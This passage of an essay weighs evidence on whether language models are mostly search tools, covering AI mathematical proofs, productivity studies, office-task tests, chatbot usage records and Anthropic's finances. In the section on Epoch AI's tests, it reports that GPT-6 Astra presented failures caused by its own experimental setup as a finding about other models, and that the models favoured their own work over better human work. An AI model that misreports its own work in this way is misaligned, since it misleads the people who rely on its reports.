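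On average, people valued the events they found at $27.93 when they used the ordinary page with filters, $24.97 when the chatbot replaced it and $30.44 when the chatbot was added to it. The $2.51 advantage of the combined version over filters alone is small compared with the spread of the answers, many of which were either $5 or less or $50 or more.

Those amounts are what people would pay for a concert or a show, not for the tool that helped them find it. Spatharioti and colleagues' participants rated their experience with the language model 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search engine, but they did not have to pay for either. Short experiments are also weak evidence about habits. People who buy the wrong car will eventually find out, and may then check more carefully next time or go back to ordinary search. Participants who chose the wrong SUV in the experiment never had to live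 with the choice, and even the field experiment with Google's summaries followed people for only two weeks.

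## Tests of work other than finding information

Part of the search claim is that language models' other uses are too unreliable, or too small as businesses, to matter much. Mathematics, programming and office work are good tests of reliability, provided that the models do the work themselves. A model that finds someone else's solution to a problem can appear to have solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive mistook solutions that a model had found for new ones and wrongly announced a breakthrough.

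### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996. When the research group Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 652 of them were still unsolved. Researchers now use the collection as an informal test of AI.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek reported in *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site means only that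 Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had merely taken answers from the internet and repeated them. That is a fair reply to Weil, but it understates the result, because GPT-5 found papers that the catalogue's maintainer had missed. The episode is therefore good evidence for the first part of the search claim, that models are useful for finding existing information.

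It also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result is new. Bloom missed ten published solutions, so a model's "discovery" on an obscure problem may already be in a forgotten paper. Solving a problem that many specialists have worked on for years is better evidence that a model found something new, because those specialists would probably know of an earlier solution.

### Proofs of open problems

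The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a problem of that sort. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009, and some researchers built their careers around trying to prove it. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof by an AI system.

The conjecture is about how often a quantum computer has to read its input, a long string of 0s and 1s, to answer a yes-or-no question. After T reads, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with a degree of at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example of such a polynomial with four bits:

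f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. Bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, because each matters only when the other is 1. To predict the quantum computer's answer, an ordinary computer should read bit 4 first, then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the others hardly matter.

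This method is quick only if there is always an influential bit to read. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that there is:

largest influence of any bit ≥ a fixed power of v/d

Here d is the polynomial's degree and v is its variance, which measures how much its value varies between inputs. The formula does not depend on the string's length, so the influence cannot be spread ever more thinly over a longer string. This means that on most randomly chosen strings, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

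PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. There was no earlier proof for it to find. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls a 2019 attempt that turned out to be wrong, and a Stanford group had proved only a special case in August 2026. The new proof builds on older ideas, so it still counts as retrieval in Shalizi's wide sense, but a search engine could not have returned it.

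A single success doesn't show how often such systems fail, but OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a rough idea. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. That puts its success rate at about 9%, even if partial progress counts as success. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

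One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the paper that night. Her husband, Aaronson, published her reaction on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers in the field normally use. Farrell and colleagues had expected models to do worst on rare or new problems. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a proof that settles a famous problem using a new construction.

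More results followed in November, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also determined how fast a computer can multiply two large square matrices (tables of numbers). For matrices with n rows, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and the best possible method takes about n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the proof that no method can do better. He had thought that proving any limit above n² would be about as hard as solving P versus NP, the field's most famous problem.

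### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, lets mathematicians trust many of these proofs before they understand them. The author, human or machine, writes out every step, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a persuasive but false argument fails. According to a count by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean proofs.

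Someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as any odd number. Lean will accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so checking them is much less work than reading the proof as well.

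Checking proofs by computer can save people an enormous amount of reading. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. A computer can check either version, but no person could have read the first. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematical physics: physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of a proof while its 1,147-page written version remained unreleased.

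Lean does not check whether a paper is readable or treats earlier researchers fairly. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. In August 2026, experts accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in its mathematical work (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Scientific American, 2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

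### A disputed discovery in biology

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the objection in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

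Both accounts could be true. Two groups searching the same public databases for the same kind of pattern may well find the same enzymes, and Anthropic's staff could have steered the agents without seeing anyone's conversations. Full records of the agents' instructions would help settle how much of the work Claude did.

Even by Anthropic's account, the discovery came from a search, although the search was of raw data rather than other people's conclusions. Anyone can confirm that the DNA sequences are in the databases, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and nobody knew as of early October.

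### Programming

Programming falls between mathematics and biology in how fully a computer can check the work, because a computer can run code but can't fully judge it. In July 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published the best-known experiment on whether AI helps programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

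Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They had accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, so they spent a good deal of time reading and rejecting code. These were experts working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and a beginner or someone starting a new program might have worked faster with AI.

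METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

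Suppose, for example, that a developer has 20 tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for ten of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving across all 20 is 25%, but if the developer submits only the ten tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving.

The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good reason to be cautious about self-reports. Developers who feel faster may not be, and people who say a chatbot saves them time at work may also be wrong.

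In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had also written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of ready-made code). In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Ordinary tests try a program on particular inputs, while a proof covers every input within stated limits. One proof shows that certain programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

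Work of this kind used to take a great deal of expert labor. According to Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, experts needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4. The two efforts are not equivalent, because the new proofs cover narrower properties. Proving that a program never crashes, for example, does not prove that it gives the right answer.

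### Epoch AI's own jobs

Much office work can't be tested automatically. To measure how well AI does such work, Epoch AI gave it tasks from its own staff and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial on one researcher's work, in which the AI failed every task.

The larger version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models was given about as much background as a new employee would get, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

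Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, each meeting an average of 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not mean 65% of the job is automated, since the models may have met the easier points. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

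The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, but it allowed them too little output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. The program ran as written, so nothing in the code stopped this. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

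By the November round, Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

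This is a small test by one organization, and its staff wrote the tasks and set the standard. A new employee would also get feedback and a second try. Still, the test is closer to real office work than most benchmarks. Its results also match the impression of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that it was often as good as an expert and that its remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

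The search claim is partly right about this kind of work, since an employer could not yet give these jobs to a model and accept the results unchecked. But few people use AI that way. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites Epoch AI's own polling, which finds that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Whether this helps depends on how long they take to check and fix the result.

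### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a person D hours, checking an AI's attempt takes C hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. Someone who does the task from scratch whenever the attempt fails will spend, on average,

C + (1 − p) × D

Trying the AI first saves time on average only if the time needed to check its work (C) is less than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would take to do the task (p × D). Suppose a task takes a person five hours and the model succeeds 60% of the time. If the task is to write code that has a thorough set of tests, checking might take five minutes, and the average time, including redoing failed attempts, falls to about two hours. If the task is to summarize twenty reports, a careful check might require reading most of them. If that takes four hours, the average rises to six hours, which is longer than doing the task without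 the AI.

When a computer can easily check the work, a model can also make several attempts and the computer can pick out one that worked. If each independent attempt has a 60% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on the same checks.

This helps explain why the same generation of models can settle famous mathematical problems but fail at a research report. On a single attempt, a model is far more likely to answer an ordinary search question correctly than to prove an open conjecture. But Lean rejects failed proofs, while users receive wrong search answers along with correct ones. A proof that has passed Lean is therefore much more dependable than an AI search answer, so the first part of the search claim is wrong if "reliable" describes what the user finally receives.

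A check has to be accurate as well as cheap. If it lets through a share w of wrong attempts and all of the right ones, then

share of accepted attempts that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × w)

If a check passes 5% of wrong attempts (w = 5%), 97% of accepted work is right on an easy task, where p is 60%, but only 69% is right on a hard one, where p is 10%. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one will pass, but it does not raise that 69%. Lean brings w close to zero, at least when the theorem is stated correctly, so it works even for problems that models usually fail to solve.

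### Where the explanation falls short

Automated tests are a much less reliable check on code than Lean is on proofs. In August 2025 METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the automated tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, but that none of the passing solutions it reviewed was ready to use. They often lacked documentation or adequate tests of their own, or were poorly written. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of three software projects would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The result held after METR adjusted for inconsistency in reviewers' decisions.

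These results can be reconciled with the explanation, because the tests didn't cover documentation and clarity. But the explanation is then harder to apply, because how easy code is to check depends on what is being checked. It is easy to check a program's behaviour on known inputs, but it takes an experienced person to judge whether colleagues will be able to maintain it in five years.

Differences between models are harder to explain. Mathematics and programming both allow automatic checks, yet a model can be the best at one and not the other. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional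 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A model's performance evidently also depends on what its company chooses to train for.

AI can do some work reliably without any check. AI search makes almost no mistakes about capital cities, because many texts state them correctly. A check also doesn't have to be automatic to be quick. A person can tell at a glance whether a chart is clear, though no program can. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

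An easy check also helps only if someone runs it. A program can tell within a second whether a link leads to an error page, yet many of Grok 3's links in the Tow Center's test did. Checking that a real page supports a sentence takes longer, and a company could give that job to another model. Models preferred their own work in Epoch AI's test, which suggests that they are not yet dependable judges. If they become dependable, summaries will be easier to check, and AI search should become more reliable for the same reason that AI mathematics has.

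## Usage records: what people ask chatbots for

Tests of mathematics, programming and office work cannot show whether uses other than search are too small to matter much, because a model can be good at a task that hardly anyone gives it. Chatbot companies keep records of what people type, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published studies of their own records.

### OpenAI's study of 2025

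Aaron Chatterji and other economists, some of them OpenAI staff, published *How People Use ChatGPT* in September 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts their sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, all from consumer plans. According to Sherwood News, the researchers left out users who were under 18, had not logged in or had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. By July 2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 2.5 billion messages a day.

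The team took one message at random from each conversation and had a language model choose one of 24 labels for it, such as "translation" or "how-to advice". They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "and in winter?" means little without them. No researcher read the messages. The researchers compared the model's labels with people's judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then grouped the labels into broader topics.

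"Seeking information", the topic closest to web search, rose from 14% to 24% in a year. Writing fell from 36% to 24%. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, and creative ideas, stayed at around 29%.

The number of writing requests still grew, but more slowly than ChatGPT use as a whole. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, work and personal messages were about equally common in June 2024. Over the following year, personal messages grew about eightfold and work messages more than threefold, so the total grew between fivefold and sixfold. On those figures, writing requests grew nearly fourfold and requests for information about tenfold.

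Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 49% of them under "asking", 40% under "doing", which means producing something such as a letter or code, and 11% under "expressing", which covers the rest. "Asking" is much broader than search, because it includes requests for advice on personal decisions.

### Where search stops

The detailed labels show how much depends on the definition. These figures are for the study's whole period, and each row adds something to the row above:

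| What counts as search | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Specific facts about people, places and things | 18.3% |
| … and choosing products, and recipes | 21.3% |
| … and how-to advice | 29.8% |
| … and tutoring | 40.0% |
| … and health, fitness and self-care | 45.7% |
| … and writing summaries or arguments | 49.3% |

The researchers counted nothing below the second row as search. They excluded practical guidance because a chatbot can fit a study plan or an exercise routine to one person and change it when that person objects, which a web page can't do.

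Stopping there is reasonable for tutoring, because a pupil who keeps getting the same kind of fraction wrong needs someone to find the mistake in their own working, which isn't on any web page. It is less convincing for how-to advice. Someone who asks how to unblock a sink could have found the same instructions with a search engine, and would probably have done so a few years ago. Summaries are also hard to classify, because the search claim explicitly covers condensing information but the researchers count summaries as writing. Much of the other writing has little to do with finding information. Editing the user's own text accounted for 10.6% of all messages and translation for 4.5%, and in both cases the user supplies the material.

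So search makes up less than a fifth of ChatGPT use or almost half, depending on how it is defined. Counting tutoring and health advice as search makes it easier to say that chatbots are mostly search tools, but people already pay teachers and trainers for that kind of help. A definition that broad therefore doesn't support the assumption that the market for chatbots is no bigger than the market for web search.

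### Newer figures from OpenAI

OpenAI now regularly publishes similar data under the name Signals. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and draws on a million consumer messages a month. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 spreadsheets in the release. Writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4%, and practical guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1%. Requests to make or analyse images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

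Seeking information accounted for about one in five messages, roughly the same share as writing. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the share for seeking information had risen less than earlier data suggested.

The difference between this figure and the 24% from 2025 does not show that people search less, because the two were sampled differently. The 2025 study sampled conversations and took one message from each, while Signals samples messages directly, as OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains, so long conversations count for more in Signals. Suppose people have eight conversations to look something up, each with two messages, and two tutoring sessions, each with 20 messages. Lookups make up 80% of the conversations but only 16 of the 56 messages, or 29%. If people who want a fact tend to leave once they have it, Signals will give a lower figure for search even when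 nobody's behaviour has changed.

When OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million, it also revised the figures for earlier months, so the old and new versions of the series do not match, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

OpenAI's quarterly reports emphasize work. *From asking to doing* (August 2026) described AI as moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its main evidence was that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings and does not show a change over time. Over the 27 months in Signals, the share of messages about work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. If doing always made up 60% of work messages and 28% of the rest, that fall alone would have reduced doing from about 45% of all messages to 38%, the opposite of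 what the title suggests.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) states that within six months of signing up, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. This is a running total, so it cannot fall. Someone who generates one image and then goes back to asking for recipes still counts as a broader user.

Many work messages resemble search. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks at work, along with content creation and health-related documentation. In October the company sorted work messages into 165 activities from a US government database of occupations. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the largest group in the United States in early 2026 was making decisions and solving problems, at 21.6%. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0%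 in a year. These labels describe what an answer is for, so they don't show how much of this use is search. For example, a manager who asks which of two courier firms delivers on Saturdays is looking up a fact to make a decision.

### An outside count

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Researchers collected them without relying on OpenAI, from a panel of American volunteers that included 65,689 adults. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28. Health was the most common at 10.2%, ahead of work and making images. People asked a question in 80% of the health conversations and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

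The share for health also depends on the method. When the researchers used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support, they found it in 22%.

In conversations about politics, users rarely tested what ChatGPT told them. Only 0.22% of these conversations included a request for evidence, and in only 0.36% did the user introduce a source of their own. People who disagreed with an answer usually just repeated their existing opinion. Some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, but the figures fit the earlier finding that most ChatGPT users say they do not click on links.

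### Facts and judgements

A message that seeks information may not have an answer that anyone could look up. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factoid queries, which a single verifiable source can settle, from analytical queries, which need comparison, prediction, instructions or advice. Asking for the capital of France is a factoid query, while asking about the pros and cons of living there is analytical. Factoid queries can be serious. In one of the paper's examples, someone allergic to one antibiotic asks whether another is safe.

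The study used four collections of real prompts gathered between 2023 and 2025. The researchers labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran them on more than 1.8 million prompts. They defined information seeking broadly, as any request that needs knowledge beyond what the user has supplied. This includes mathematics problems and general programming questions, but not requests to write code.

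On this definition, about 40% of users' messages sought information. That happens to match the fourth row of the table above, although the data and the labels are different. About 60% of these queries were analytical. Multiplying the shares gives

0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of messages seeking a fact

0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of messages seeking a judgement or advice

The 16% is close to the 18.3% that OpenAI's researchers found for specific facts. Two teams using different data therefore put plain fact-finding at roughly a sixth to a fifth of chatbot use, at least up to 2025.

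The collections varied widely around the 40% average. Information seeking reached 74% among prompts donated by about 1,000 survey respondents, who each chose up to ten, and 42% on a website where visitors try out different models. In WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, 56% of prompts asked for content such as stories, summaries or translations. None of these groups is typical of the public. People who choose which prompts to donate may prefer sensible questions to embarrassing ones, and people who want free access may be unusually heavy users. Ceron and colleagues analysed only English prompts.

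### Whether web search improved the answers

Ceron and colleagues then put queries to three models from 2026, with and without web search. They checked answers to factoid queries with a program that breaks each answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.890 without search and 0.896 with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, improved by more than chance would explain, from 0.867 to 0.916. The researchers speculate that small models may gain more from search.

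This seems to contradict the audits of AI search, in which a model that always searched did much better on trending topics than one that searched only sometimes. The difference is probably due to the age of the questions, which people asked between 2023 and 2025. Models released in 2026 could have learned most of the answers in training, whereas search helps more when the facts are newer than the model.

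The researchers also used a language model to check for other faults, including flattery, assuming that the user is American, and giving guidance without suitable warnings. It found faults at an average rate of 10.4% for analytical queries and 6.4% for factoid ones. Measured against human judgments, 87% of the faults it flagged were real, and it caught 75% of the real faults. If these figures hold throughout, the true rates are about 1.16 times as high (0.87/0.75), which would put the analytical rate near 12%.

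Missing warnings accounted for most of the gap, affecting 21.3% of answers to analytical queries and 7.3% of answers to factoid ones. An answer can leave out "see a doctor" and still be correct, and some users would prefer it without the reminder. Ceron and colleagues did not measure whether the analytical answers were accurate, which is hard to do when reasonable people would answer differently. Their accuracy scores therefore cover only factoid queries, the less common kind.

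Search did not reliably reduce the other faults either. It helped Gemini on every measure, but the average fault rate across models and measures rose from 8.8% to 10.8%. The paper's text lists flattery among the clearest improvements, which is inconsistent with its table, where the rate rises from 9.0% to 19.1% with search.

### Claude and Copilot

Records from other companies show a different mix of uses, partly because their customers are different. In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations with the Claude chatbot. OpenAI's researchers had found that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Many programmers prefer Claude, so part of this gap reflects a real difference in how people use the two chatbots.

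Some of programming's share in Anthropic's data comes from the method. Anthropic matched conversations to a list of job tasks and left personal conversations that matched no job out of the total. If 10 of 100 conversations are about programming, 40 are about other job tasks and 50 are personal, programming is 10% of all the conversations but 20% of those that match a job.

The same edition found that "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Chatterji and colleagues, however, found that asking had grown faster than doing in ChatGPT. Both trends can be true, since ChatGPT was adding hundreds of millions of people with everyday questions while Claude's users were handing over more of their work.

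In *It's About Time* (2025), Costa-Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025 and found large differences between phone and desktop use. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour of the day, and people wanted advice as well as information. On desktop computers, work and technology led during office hours. Ceron and colleagues cite the study as evidence that seeking information is among the most common uses of chatbots, but a company whose customers mostly use phones would record far more of it than one whose customers mostly use desktop computers.

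### Counting trips to the web

Another method is to count every question that sends the chatbot to the web, regardless of what the user wants. OpenAI did this in November 2026 and put ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's, according to *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026), which adds that traffic data give a different result.

This definition is precise, but it depends on the software's behaviour as much as the user's. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru is looking up a fact whether or not ChatGPT opens a web page to answer, and a request for a business plan may set off several searches even if the user doesn't think of it as a search. The company also decides how readily its model searches. MediaPost reported figures from Semrush, which sells marketing software, that put the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search switched on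 at anywhere from 15% to 66.3% over time. People's need for information can hardly have changed that much, so most of the swing presumably came from changes to the product.

A report that put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month dropped its comparison with search engines in November 2026 because its compilers could no longer reliably separate the use of AI for search from other uses (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

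### What the records leave out

OpenAI's data cover accounts that individuals manage, but not companies' accounts or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses. They also exclude requests sent through the programming interface, which lets another company's software send text straight to the model. For example, if an insurer uses this interface to have a model read 50,000 claim forms overnight, Signals does not include those requests.

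This affects the trends as well as the totals. Technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, but OpenAI's report on early 2026 says that Codex is probably drawing technical work towards coding agents. A programmer who switches from the chatbot to Codex disappears from the count even as their use of AI increases, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost interest in using AI for programming. Anthropic's index does cover the programming interface, where computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of traffic.

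Some omissions from chatbot records make search look bigger than it is, but the omission of Google's AI Overviews, which are purely AI search, makes it look smaller. The records also exclude pupils under 18, so the figures for tutoring are probably low.

A count of messages also gives every request equal weight, although the cost of running a model depends largely on how much text it processes. At a hypothetical company, 90 employees each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, and each question and its answer total 300 words. Ten programmers each give a coding agent five jobs a day, and the agent reads and writes 200,000 words of code and notes for each job. The questions make up 900 of the 950 requests, or about 95%, but only 270,000 of about 10.3 million words, or less than 3%.

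The number of requests also doesn't measure their value. The 900 questions might save each employee a few minutes, or one of them might stop the company from signing a bad lease. The programmers' 50 jobs might produce a new product or code that somebody has to throw away. What customers pay is a better, but imperfect, guide to value, and it appears in company accounts rather than usage records.

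## Company accounts: which uses bring in money

AI companies rarely publish what they earn from each use of their models, but their accounts show who pays them and on what terms. Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed. American companies must publish their finances before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it added third-quarter results. Those results are unaudited, but investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so the figures deserve more trust than those in executives' public remarks. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from its executives or from journalists who have seen documents meant for investors.

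### Anthropic's filed results

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives recognized revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters from the amended filing. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
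| April to June | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Growth has since slowed, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars than the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion.

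Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The company also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, most of which has little to do with the cost of running Claude. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of the loss to financing that investors can convert into shares, because the value of what Anthropic owed them rose with its valuation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash from its operations than it paid out. That description is generous,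 since the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers raised the cash figure, and operating expenses for the half-year were still $693 million higher than revenue.

### What Anthropic's customers buy

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made about $13 billion, or 80% of its revenue, from usage-based sales, in which customers pay according to how much they use the model. The rest presumably came mostly from fixed-price monthly subscriptions. The split between usage and subscriptions only roughly matches the one between businesses and consumers, because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff and a freelance programmer may pay by usage. But people who ask a chatbot for recipes or travel tips seldom pay by usage, so most of the $13 billion probably came from businesses and programmers.

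Anthropic gets much of its revenue from large customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the total includes some "prosumers". If every customer had spent only the minimum for its group, they would have paid about $5.2 billion, or 15% of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $35 billion over those twelve months. The true share must be higher, but the counts don't show by how much, since a customer in the top group could have spent $11 million or $1 billion.

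Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Some of them may be experimenting, and their managers may cut the budget later. Still, after a year of use, these customers know more about the product's faults than someone who has only seen a demonstration.

Programming is the best-documented use. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, had run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. This share excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools. The figure is self-reported and out of date, because Anthropic's revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter. Still, it contradicts Marcus's view in 2023 that programming and copywriting were far too small to matter.

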